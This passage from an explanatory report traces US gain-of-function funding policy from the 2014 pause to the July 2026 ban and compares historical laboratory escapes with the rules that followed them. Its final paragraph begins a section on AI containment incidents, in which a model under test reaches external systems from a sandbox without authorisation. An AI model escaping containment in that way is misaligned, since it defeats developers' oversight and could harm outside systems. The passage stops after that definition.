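The pause set back the researchers whose work it stopped. During it, Kawaoka's team used a system with no live virus to look for mutations that help a bird flu enzyme work in mammalian cells. Testing whether the mutations also helped the virus multiply required live virus, and in December 2017 the team was only about to propose that experiment, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Fouchier's approved studies of H5 and H7 bird flu were on hold, and he would have to resubmit them. Collins called the 11 projects that had stayed stopped "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*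 (2017).

Pauses also damaged careers. In Gryphon's interviews, which appear in Pandora Report's *Additional Interview Data* (2024), researchers said they were especially disruptive for students and postdoctoral scientists. Several laboratory heads would not put trainees on gain-of-function projects, in case another pause delayed their degrees or kept them from a job. Large laboratories could probably switch to other work, but a small one with a single line of research might not survive.

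Stanley, the board's chairman, feared that the moratorium "may have delayed vital research" but thought the added scrutiny could improve safety, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*.

These views come from people with a stake in the research, and none of those people names a vaccine, drug or warning that the public went without. The exemptions also limited the harm, since the MERS mouse projects, which had the clearest medical purpose, could resume after about two months. The best-supported complaint is that the pause lasted more than three years with no fixed end, when researchers could have planned around a one-year pause.

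### What the framework conceded

Critics of the research thought the government had conceded too much to end the pause. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected to the third criterion, which requires the risks to be justified in comparison with the benefits but does not require the benefits to be greater. He called that "insufficient to protect the public".

Lipsitch welcomed the framework as "a small step forward" but saw a loophole in the fourth criterion. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether one particular bird flu strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. Only the dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty, so the scientist can always truthfully say that there is no safer alternative. Lipsitch thought the question was not very useful, because every strain in nature is different. Reviewers could close the loophole by asking what the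 answer was for and whether safer work would serve the same purpose, but the criterion does not require them to.

Inglesby approved of the department-level review but worried about an exemption for surveillance, the collecting and sequencing of viruses to track their evolution. He argued that a surveillance purpose does not make a new strain any less dangerous. He also thought the framework gave too little detail on how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits or judge a laboratory's competence, and he would have kept the pause until the framework had been shown to work. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the advisory board, believed laboratories could do the research safely but worried about publication, because the framework asked only for "responsible" communication and did not settle who should see the details.

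The government also dropped or postponed the board's two most far-reaching proposals. Privately funded research stayed outside the framework, although Lipsitch wanted the moratorium itself to cover it. In 2023 Gryphon estimated that private companies do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The White House guidance left out the proposed accident database, which Ritterson and Casagrande had urged the board to recommend.

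The missing database is the omission most closely connected with the CDC accidents. Those accidents made officials doubt their estimate of how often laboratories fail, and the analysis they commissioned could not provide a better one because records were lacking. Three years later, reviewers still had no national figures on how often laboratories have accidents when they had to judge whether a project's risks were justified.

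## What replaced the funding pause after 2017?

In 2017, a health department framework replaced the pause with a review of the riskiest proposals. The framework lasted until 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension. A government-wide policy dated 20 July 2026 then barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

### How the 2017 review worked

Few projects reached the health department's panel. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by the department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes how they reached it. P3CO stands for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".

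1. NIH's peer reviewers judged the proposal's scientific merit, as they do for any grant.
2. The funding agency decided whether the work involved an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. In practice this was NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID. If so, it sent the project to the department with an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
3. The department's review group decided whether the work was acceptable for funding, and could recommend changes.
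4. NIAID made the final decision and wrote any changes into the terms of the grant.

Between 2018 and 2024 the group reviewed four projects.

| Referred | Project | Review group's decision | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could evolve to spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
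| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest, until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The first two projects were left over from the pause. Peer reviewers had approved them in 2013, and during the pause the researchers spent the money on other work. The group cleared both after finding that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch had warned in 2017 that this criterion was too easy to meet. The group received only two new projects in about seven years. It was stricter with those and turned down the enhancement work in both.

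### Who decided what counted

Critics of the framework argued that researchers and funders could keep a project from the review group by deciding that the definition did not cover it. The researcher who described the experiment wanted the grant, and the institute that classified the experiment would also fund it. The dispute over the Wuhan coronavirus grant had been similar, because NIH itself had decided that the pause did not apply to the grant.

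Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, accuses universities of countersigning risky proposals to collect the overhead payments that come with grants. He also blames NIAID's leaders for encouraging the research. In a 2025 statement reproduced by the conservative news site Townhall (2025), the White House complained more broadly that oversight had for decades lacked enforcement, transparency and control from the top.

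Defenders of the policy say the definition was narrow on purpose, because the government's biosecurity advisory board had wanted extra review for only a small subset of this research. Four projects in seven years fits that explanation, but it would also fit a process that missed projects it should have reviewed. To tell which, an outsider would need to see the projects that NIH considered and did not refer, and the department's page lists only those that the group reviewed.

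### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy to replace the framework. According to NIH, it also absorbed two older policies on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes two regulated categories, dual use research and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy barred federal funding for research in either category in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

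The 2024 policy had little time to work. NIH published its instructions on 10 January 2025, and on 5 May Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Three days later Nina Schor, a deputy director of NIH, told the agency's scientists in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that the order overrode NIH's plans for applying the policy.

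The order also immediately ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern, such as China, or in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended other federally funded work of this kind at least until the new policy was ready, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. According to the University of Maine, NIH applied both measures even to collaborations that involved no funding, and told all grant holders to review their current research.

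NIH's staff then disagreed with their superiors about how wide the suspension should be. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* gives the agency's account. The director's office had asked NIAID for every project that could fall under the definition. NIAID's staff identified them, but then removed the ones they judged didn't really qualify. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

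Critics of the 2017 framework saw this as a funder openly narrowing the definition, but the staff's shorter list may have been more sensible. The projects that the government paused do not look much like a list of pandemic threats. About half of the 40 were connected with tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the other projects were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen.

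The science office missed its 120-day deadline of 2 September 2025 by more than ten months. As in 2014, a temporary halt lasted much longer than officials had planned.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The 2014 pause was temporary. The rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research.

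The definition has two parts. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules;
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
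- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product.

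Unlike the 2017 framework, the new definition includes any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals or plants, so its second part mostly determines which research is covered. A laboratory that grows tuberculosis bacteria in rising doses of a new antibiotic to learn how resistance develops is deliberately producing the third outcome on the list. Whether the government may fund this work depends on whether the resistant bacteria could do serious harm to society.

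A footnote makes that judgement harder by requiring officials to weigh the benefit against the possible harm when research would help to develop vaccines or drugs. The ban therefore includes some of the risk-benefit weighing that the 2017 framework relied on. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu.

A separate ban bars agencies from funding any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Before funding other foreign projects that could pose a threat, agencies must assess the risk and the quality of local oversight. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, though the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

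### What outside review can still allow

The policy's second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers experiments that might produce one of the seven outcomes. The government can fund these after an independent review.

The researcher must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it may, the researcher and a university committee of at least five life scientists analyse the risks and benefits. An agency that is considering the proposal then asks for a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and sends both to a single government-wide review body. That body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision.

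Under the 2017 framework, the review group could approve the creation of a more dangerous virus if the benefits justified it and the laboratory took precautions. The new body decides whether an experiment is dangerous gain-of-function research, and if it is, no precautions make it eligible. The risk plan must change the experiment so that the dangerous result will not occur. The two bird flu projects that the department cleared after 2018 would probably fail this test in their original form.

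The line between the two categories is unclear. Research is "dangerous" if it carries a substantial risk of a listed outcome, and "potential" if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose members include many of the affected scientists, called the distinction ambiguous. Wain-Hobson rejects the criticism. He thinks it is sensible to review unclear cases individually, since no list can anticipate every experiment.

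### Enforcement and penalties

The agencies that fund the research enforce the policy, mainly through the terms of their grants. They can revoke funding at once and bar a researcher or institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. An institution may be held responsible for a researcher's violation. If a project unexpectedly turns into something that may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the change can bring the same penalties.

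Lawyers writing on Mondaq point to a further risk under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain public money through false statements. Grant holders must agree that complying with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which would make such a lawsuit easier to win.

These measures narrow the gap that critics saw in the 2017 framework. The researcher still makes the first classification, but a designated university official must certify the application, and the funding agency must look for projects that the researcher has misclassified. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of researchers' declarations that the policy does not apply, but there is no minimum, so it could audit very few.

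The penalties may also discourage harmless work. A researcher can lose five years of funding for flagging too little, but loses only time for flagging too much. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Wain-Hobson replies that NIH has no reason to want that. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather the government spend on safer facilities and training than prohibit the research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

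Privately funded research is still largely outside the rules. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report any privately funded work of this kind to their main federal funder each year. Institutions that receive none can choose whether to follow the policy, although ignoring it may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. The policy states that stopping all such research would take an act of Congress.

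### The guidance due in November 2026

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to tell universities how to comply. The policy's opening section contradicts the second deadline by allowing 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period.

It is unclear whether any agency published its guidance on time. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the policy without mentioning guidance. This is only weak evidence that none had been published, since the lawyers may have written the entry earlier.

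The delay matters most to researchers whose work the government paused in 2025. Their projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH will then send the flagged projects through the new process, so some of the 40 projects could restart once the government carries out the ban.

NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft to replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The policy might apply to accidents like the unreported tuberculosis case that GAO found.

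### The role of the Covid-19 dispute

The 2026 policy cites no laboratory accident, unlike the announcement of the 2014 pause. Its political support comes largely from the suspicion that Covid-19 began with research in a Chinese laboratory. Huxiu describes the 2025 order as a response to fears about laboratory escapes that grew after the pandemic. The White House's reasons for the order included complaints about federal funding for research in China.

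Nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory. Some people think scientists may have altered it, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Even Wain-Hobson, who strongly supports the ban, writes that the question is scientifically unsettled, though he adds that "it doesn't look good". If the virus came from animals, the strictest American rules on this research followed an event that was not a laboratory accident.

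The pandemic probably explains the timing and severity of the rules better than their content. Most of the seven prohibited outcomes appeared in the Fink report of 2004, according to Wain-Hobson, and Lipsitch published his estimates of the danger years before Covid-19. The case for limiting the research does not depend on how the pandemic began, but a president probably would not have moved from review to prohibition without the suspicion that it began in a laboratory.

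The government tightened the rules up to 2014, relaxed them in 2017 and has tightened them three times since 2024. The executive branch made all of these changes, and a later administration could reverse them. The 2026 policy does not change the select agent regulations, which are based on acts of Congress.

The science office must review the new policy at least every four years, so the first review is due by July 2030. A new president will have taken office by then and could order a replacement before the review, as Trump did a year after the 2024 policy was published.

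## Do laboratory accidents reliably lead to stricter containment?

Laboratory accidents do not reliably lead to stricter containment rules. Binding rules followed Janet Parker's death and the CDC lapses of 2014, but those cases are well known partly because the rules changed, so studying only such cases would make change seem normal. A fairer test also includes escapes that governments denied and the hundreds of small accidents that laboratories report every year.

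### Seven more escapes

H1N1 influenza viruses stopped circulating among people in 1957 and reappeared in 1977. Laboratories in China isolated one in Liaoning province and Tianjin that May and June. It soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread worldwide, mostly among people under about 20, who had no immunity to it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) puts the number of infections in the millions.

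The 1977 flu strain probably escaped in a laboratory accident or from the trial of a live vaccine that researchers had not weakened enough, but no containment rule followed. Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, yet this strain was almost identical to strains from 1950. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, it must have been in storage until about a year before its discovery. Many of the 1977 viruses were also sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) links to work on live flu vaccines. The Soviet Union told WHO about the virus in September or December 1977 (the two papers disagree), and China reported its cases in May 1978, a year after the virus appeared there. No government has accepted responsibility.

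In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk because of a fault in the exhaust of a drying machine, according to Williams, Lewis and colleagues in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*. They count at least 68 deaths, while Ross and Harper give 64 and Manheim and Lewis more than 100. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned biological weapons since 1975, so the government could hardly have tightened the site's containment in public without admitting what the site was for.

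The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but within a year people working in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing had caught the virus. In Singapore, a student working with West Nile virus fell ill in August 2003 because the samples were contaminated with SARS virus. Nobody else fell ill among the 84 people who may have been exposed. The government invited outside experts, who recommended legislation, and Parliament passed the Biological Agents and Toxins Act in 2005. The Act requires official approval to hold the most dangerous pathogens.

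In the Taiwanese case, in December 2003, a researcher at a military institute found a leaking bag of samples in a transport cabinet and put his head into the cabinet to reach the spill, without the right protective equipment. He then flew to a conference. Officials quarantined 95 of his contacts and WHO sent a team, but nobody else caught the disease. It is hard to connect any particular Taiwanese law with the accident.

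The only death was in Beijing, where two workers at the national virology institute caught SARS separately in early 2004, although neither worked with the virus. The infection spread outside the laboratory, and the mother of one of them died. Ross and Harper count nine infections in all. An expert panel concluded that staff had probably taken a batch of incompletely inactivated virus from the high-containment area to a diarrhoea research laboratory. The head of China's disease control agency resigned. In November 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that graded laboratories by biosafety level and required approval for the most dangerous experiments.

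Two laboratory SARS cases led to new national rules, but only in the countries where they happened. In 2014, CDC made much the same two mistakes, with a contaminated flu sample and with anthrax that staff wrongly believed was dead.

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, the site of the government's Institute for Animal Health. Waste water containing live virus had leaked from old, damaged drains into the soil, and vehicles had most likely carried contaminated soil to a farm. Officials had about 2,000 animals slaughtered, and the European Union banned British exports of live animals and meat. Williams and colleagues cite a cost of £47 million. The official review described a "creeping degradation of standards" at the site. The agriculture department both licensed the site and was one of its main customers, and in 2008 ministers moved the inspections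 to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

The largest known outbreak from a laboratory or vaccine plant was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. A factory there made animal vaccines against *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes long-lasting fevers and joint pain in people. It used expired disinfectant, so live bacteria escaped in its waste gas. The outbreak caused 10,528 infections, according to *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023). The authorities withdrew the plant's vaccine licences. China adopted a Biosecurity Law in October 2020, but legislators had begun considering the draft a year earlier, before the public knew of the leak. Covid-19 then gave them a much stronger reason to pass it than the leak had.

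| Case | What escaped | Harm | What officials admitted | Binding rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 | H1N1 flu virus | Millions infected | Nothing | None |
| Birmingham, 1978 | Smallpox virus | Two infected, one died | Laboratory source, within days; the university denied fault | Compulsory notification, 1981 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax spores | 64 to over 100 deaths | Nothing until 1992 | None made public |
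| Singapore, 2003 | SARS virus | One infected | Laboratory source | Act of Parliament, 2005 |
| Taiwan, 2003 | SARS virus | One infected | Laboratory source | None clearly linked |
| Beijing, 2004 | SARS virus | 9 to 11 infected, one died | Laboratory source and poor practice | State Council regulations, 2004 |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus | About 2,000 animals slaughtered | Site as the source | Inspections moved to HSE, 2008 |
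| CDC, 2014 | Live anthrax; H5N1 in another sample | Nobody infected | Both errors, in June and July 2014 | Inactivation rules, 2017; also helped to bring on the funding pause |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | *Brucella* | 10,528 infected | Factory as the source, after months | None clearly linked |

The amount of harm an accident causes does not predict the response. CDC's errors infected nobody but contributed to two binding measures, while no one can confidently trace any rule to the outbreaks that infected the most people, in 1977 and 2019.

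### How often accidents happen

Nobody knows how many laboratory accidents there are. Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, accident databases and press reports in English, Chinese and German, and found 16 pathogen escapes and 309 infected people, eight of whom died, between 2000 and 2021. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) mistakenly gives the 309 infected people as 309 incidents, though 109 of them were infected in a single outbreak of *Salmonella* among users of American microbiology laboratories.

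Most of the recorded infections involved microbes that do not usually require high containment. Those in the second-lowest of the four risk groups caused 81 per cent of the infections, and only three infections came from the highest group, which includes Ebola. Strict rules at the top containment levels may partly explain this, but far fewer people work there. Binding rules, such as the American select agent regulations, mostly cover the pathogens that could do the most harm to the public, which account for the least recorded harm to laboratory staff.

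Many laboratory accidents are missing from journals. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted, so a search of journals alone would have missed more than half. Manheim and Lewis listed 71 high-risk events between 1975 and 2016, including some deliberate releases, and an earlier review of medical papers had found only three of them. A worker who reports an accident risks blame, the laboratory may lose funding, and a government may not want the publicity. Blacksell and colleagues say their figures could be only "the tip of the iceberg".

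Some infections produce no symptoms. In 2022, routine testing of Dutch sewage detected poliovirus, which investigators traced to a laboratory worker who felt well. Without that testing, the infection would probably have gone unnoticed.

Williams and colleagues add that the record over-represents accidents of moderate severity. A spill that infects nobody may go unnoticed, while the origin of a worldwide outbreak is hard to prove and those responsible have strong reasons to hide it. The record also over-represents accidents in open countries and accidents with pathogens that could not plausibly have come from nature. Williams and colleagues cite a crude estimate of 1.73 known exposure events a year, accidental or deliberate, and treat all such estimates as extremely tentative.

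Counts are much higher where the law requires laboratories to report. American laboratories must immediately tell the Federal Select Agent Program when a select agent infects or exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers. The numbers below come from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* for 2004 to 2010, SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* for 2015, a Federal Select Agent Program report (2022) for 2020, and the programme's annual reports for the last two years.

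| Period | Reports of releases or possible exposures | Reports in which a worker fell ill or was infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 639 | 11 |
| 2015 | 199 | 0 |
| 2020 | 158 | 1 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

None of these reports involved a death or spread to another person. The number of reports rose between 2015 and 2024, although the number of registered institutions generally fell, to 230. The totals don't show whether laboratories are having more accidents or are more willing to report them.

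Canadian laboratories have had to report incidents since a law on human pathogens came into force. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 928 incidents from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 involved a confirmed exposure. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine exposure incidents that led to infection. The periods differ slightly, but infections clearly followed only a few per cent of exposures, much as in the United States.

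Ross and Harper report that differences in method make it impossible to work out a trend from older numbers to these, so the comparison can't show whether laboratories have become safer. In 1951 two American researchers asked about 5,000 laboratories directly and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, whereas recent reviews mostly rely on what somebody chose to publish.

Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, are more hopeful. They plotted reported incidents from 1974 to 2024 beside the dates of new regulations and saw a decline that coincided with the rules. But they call the fall since 2021 inconclusive, and such a chart cannot separate fewer accidents from fewer reports. They praise the select agent programme for reducing incidents, but the programme's own counts have risen. Their national totals depend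 heavily on who reports. They found 162 incidents in the United States and 19 in China, even though China had 89 per cent of the infections, nearly all in Lanzhou.

### Accidents that left the law alone

The five American entries above cover eleven years and almost 1,500 reports. The clearest case of accidents changing the select agent regulations in that time is the inactivation requirements of 2017, which followed the errors at CDC and the army's Dugway site. The Federal Select Agent Program also seldom uses its strongest penalties. It reported carrying out 196 inspections in 2024 without suspending or revoking any registrations.

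Of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues list, a generous count links seven to a binding rule:

- The infections in Singapore and Beijing and the leak at Pirbright each led to national rules.
- The two CDC errors, the forgotten smallpox vials and the Dugway shipments contributed to the inactivation rules, the funding pause or both.

The other nine had no clear effect on the law. They include releases of poliovirus in India, Belgium and the Netherlands. In May 2012 a British government veterinary laboratory in Surrey sent out live anthrax by mistake and exposed two people. The mistake was much like the one at Dugway, but it led to no comparable British rule, and the press reported it only in December 2014.

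A death from a laboratory accident does not guarantee stricter rules. In 2009 a researcher in the United States died of plague he had caught in a laboratory, and 92 people who had been near him took antibiotics as a precaution, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that no laboratory worker has died because of regulated work since 2003. Both statements can be true because the researcher was using a weakened strain that was exempt from the regulations, and it remained exempt after his death.

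Foot-and-mouth virus accidentally infected animals at the US government's Plum Island laboratory off New York in 1978, 1980, 1981, 1987 and 2004, according to Manheim and Lewis. The island setting kept the virus away from farms, which may explain why the accidents had little effect on national rules. By contrast, a single leak at Pirbright led to a change of regulator within a year.

Laboratory accidents do not seem to lead reliably to stricter rules, even in countries with advanced laboratories. Williams and colleagues found that only six of the 26 countries with a BSL-4 laboratory had regulations for overseeing research on especially dangerous pathogens or other research that could be misused. In voluntary assessments carried out with outside experts, countries scored an average of 43.6 out of 100 for biosafety and biosecurity. Rich countries averaged 70 and poor ones about 32, so wealth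 probably matters more than a history of accidents.

### Rules that no laboratory accident caused

Some of the most important rules came from fear of what might happen. The American rules on recombinant DNA came out of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, although no recombinant DNA experiment had harmed anyone. Manheim and Lewis credit the Asilomar meetings, which began in 1973, with changing laboratory practice well beyond genetics, including the habit of "mouth pipetting", or sucking up liquids through a glass tube.

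Evidence against mouth pipetting was published almost sixty years before the biologists at Asilomar identified the practice as a danger. A German review from 1915 collected 50 typhoid infections among laboratory workers, going back to 1885, and six of the workers died. Investigators knew the cause of 23 of the infections, and 16 of those came from mouth pipetting. Accident data alone had not been enough to end this common and easily avoided cause of infection.

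The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people. Congress passed its main response, a bioterrorism act, in June 2002, about eight months after the first death, whereas the inactivation rules came two and a half years after the CDC accident. Investigators later concluded that the sender was probably a biodefence laboratory employee who had taken the spores from the laboratory. Ross and Harper therefore classify the attack as a lapse in laboratory security, but it was a crime, not an accident.

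The rules reflect that origin. The FBI checks the records of everyone who wants access to select agents. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme turned down 18 people that year, seven of them because they were in the United States unlawfully. These checks do not stop an honest scientist from using the wrong method to kill a sample, and the regulations did not define inactivation until fifteen years after the act.

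The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that the US government developed many of its biosafety and biosecurity policies in response to specific events. Those events include attacks, thefts and controversial experiments as well as accidents. The history of rules also cannot show how many events got no response.

### The theory of focusing events

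Political scientists have studied why some disasters change policy and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions such as elections and public mood. Policy is most likely to change when the three meet. A crisis can bring them together by making officials pay attention to a problem, but it does not supply the solution.

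Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. If officials learn of it first, they can define the problem before outsiders can dispute it.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers concerned with earthquakes formed an organised community that could use each disaster to press for measures it had already prepared. For a long time there was no such community for hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped end years of deadlock in Congress over who should pay for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. So the same amount of attention can lead to quite different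 results, depending on who is ready to use it.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether officials learn from such events. He warned that policy can change without much learning, for example when supporters attach an old proposal to a new disaster. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor, Crow and Birkland examined Covid-19 and argued that the idea needs adjusting for long-running crises because they lack the suddenness of an earthquake.

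The definition fits the laboratory cases quite well. It explains how CDC's errors could matter although nobody fell ill, because they suggested that something worse was possible. It also explains the lack of response to Sverdlovsk and the 1977 influenza. Officials in Moscow knew, or could have found out, what had happened at Sverdlovsk long before the public did. People around the world knew about the influenza outbreak but did not connect it with an accident.

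### Four conditions compared

Birkland and Kingdon suggest several conditions that might decide whether an accident leads to a rule. The table below compares the nine cases on four of them. "Publicity" means that the public learned of the laboratory source within weeks, and "a regulator with powers" means one that could already have stopped the work. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Publicity | Independent inquiry | Existing proposal | Regulator with powers | New binding rule |
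|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Birmingham, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unused | Yes |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore, 2003 | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Yes |
| Taiwan, 2003 | Yes | Partly | None known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Beijing, 2004 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | Yes |
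| CDC, 2014 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |

Publicity is the explanation that best fits the results. Five of the six accidents with a quickly known laboratory source led to a binding rule, and none of the other three clearly did. The 1966 Birmingham outbreak had more than 70 cases but did not affect the rules, because nobody traced it to the laboratory at the time. In 1978 only two people caught the disease, but doctors and officials suspected the same laboratory at once.

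How quickly people suspect a laboratory depends largely on the pathogen. By 1978 smallpox was gone from nature. SARS had no known outbreak anywhere after July 2003, and Britain had no foot-and-mouth disease on its farms in the summer of 2007. An infection with any of these almost had to come from a laboratory. But influenza is always circulating, and livestock carry *Brucella* and anthrax, so the Soviet government could plausibly blame anthrax infections on bad meat. The bias that Williams and colleagues describe in the accident record therefore seems to affect the rules as well.

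Independent inquiries follow nearly the same pattern, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of publicity. Governments tend to appoint an inquiry because the public already knows about the accident. An inquiry can still add something, as when the experts in Singapore recommended a law where the country had none, and when Shooter's team found failings at Birmingham that official visitors had missed. But after the London smallpox outbreak of 1973, which was publicized and killed two people, ministers chose a voluntary scheme even though the inquiry had asked for legal powers.

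Existing proposals are a poor guide to whether an accident will lead to a new rule, but a better guide to how quickly the rule comes and what it contains. Singapore legislated without an existing proposal, as far as is known, and China's draft law was moving through the legislature before the Lanzhou leak became public. After Parker's death, ministers turned to ideas that committees had put forward in 1974 and 1975. The dispute over the ferret flu experiments similarly shaped the response to the CDC lapses. Beijing's regulations came within seven months, and the health ministry had already issued a laboratory safety standard in 2002.

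Having a regulator with enforcement powers does not predict stricter rules well either. HSE could have acted against Bedson's laboratory before 1978, and Chinese officials could withdraw the Lanzhou plant's licences without any new rule. If existing powers can deal with the offender, there may be less pressure for a new law. Powers to make rules are more useful than powers to inspect, because they let a government tighten the rules without passing a new act. British ministers used existing acts after Birmingham and Pirbright, and American officials changed the inactivation rules under the act of 2002.

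Nine cases are too few to prove any of this. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table, and the effects of conditions that usually occur together cannot be separated. The three SARS infections happened within nine months, under governments that were all recovering from the same epidemic, so they are closer to one case than to three. The countries also differ in other ways. The Soviet Union had no free press, independent inquiries or public regulators of weapons laboratories, and the lack of any one of these might explain the silence after Sverdlovsk.

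The choice of cases is also a problem because these are famous accidents, which are more likely than most to have been publicised. An accident may also be better remembered because a law followed it. Deciding whether a rule resulted from an accident takes judgement too. Someone who counted the Chinese Biosecurity Law as a response to Lanzhou, for example, would conclude that harm and existing proposals matter more, and publicity less.

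Canada's 928 reports would make a better sample, because they include accidents that no newspaper covered. A researcher could check which accidents led the government or the laboratories to change a rule, and compare those that became public with similar ones that did not. This would measure the effect of publicity more directly, but only in a country that already had strict reporting rules.

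## Which AI incidents of 2026 resemble a laboratory escape, and what did the developers change?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test a new model's hacking skills before release. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have no connection to the internet. An AI containment incident occurs when a model in testing, training or use reaches external systems without authorisation.

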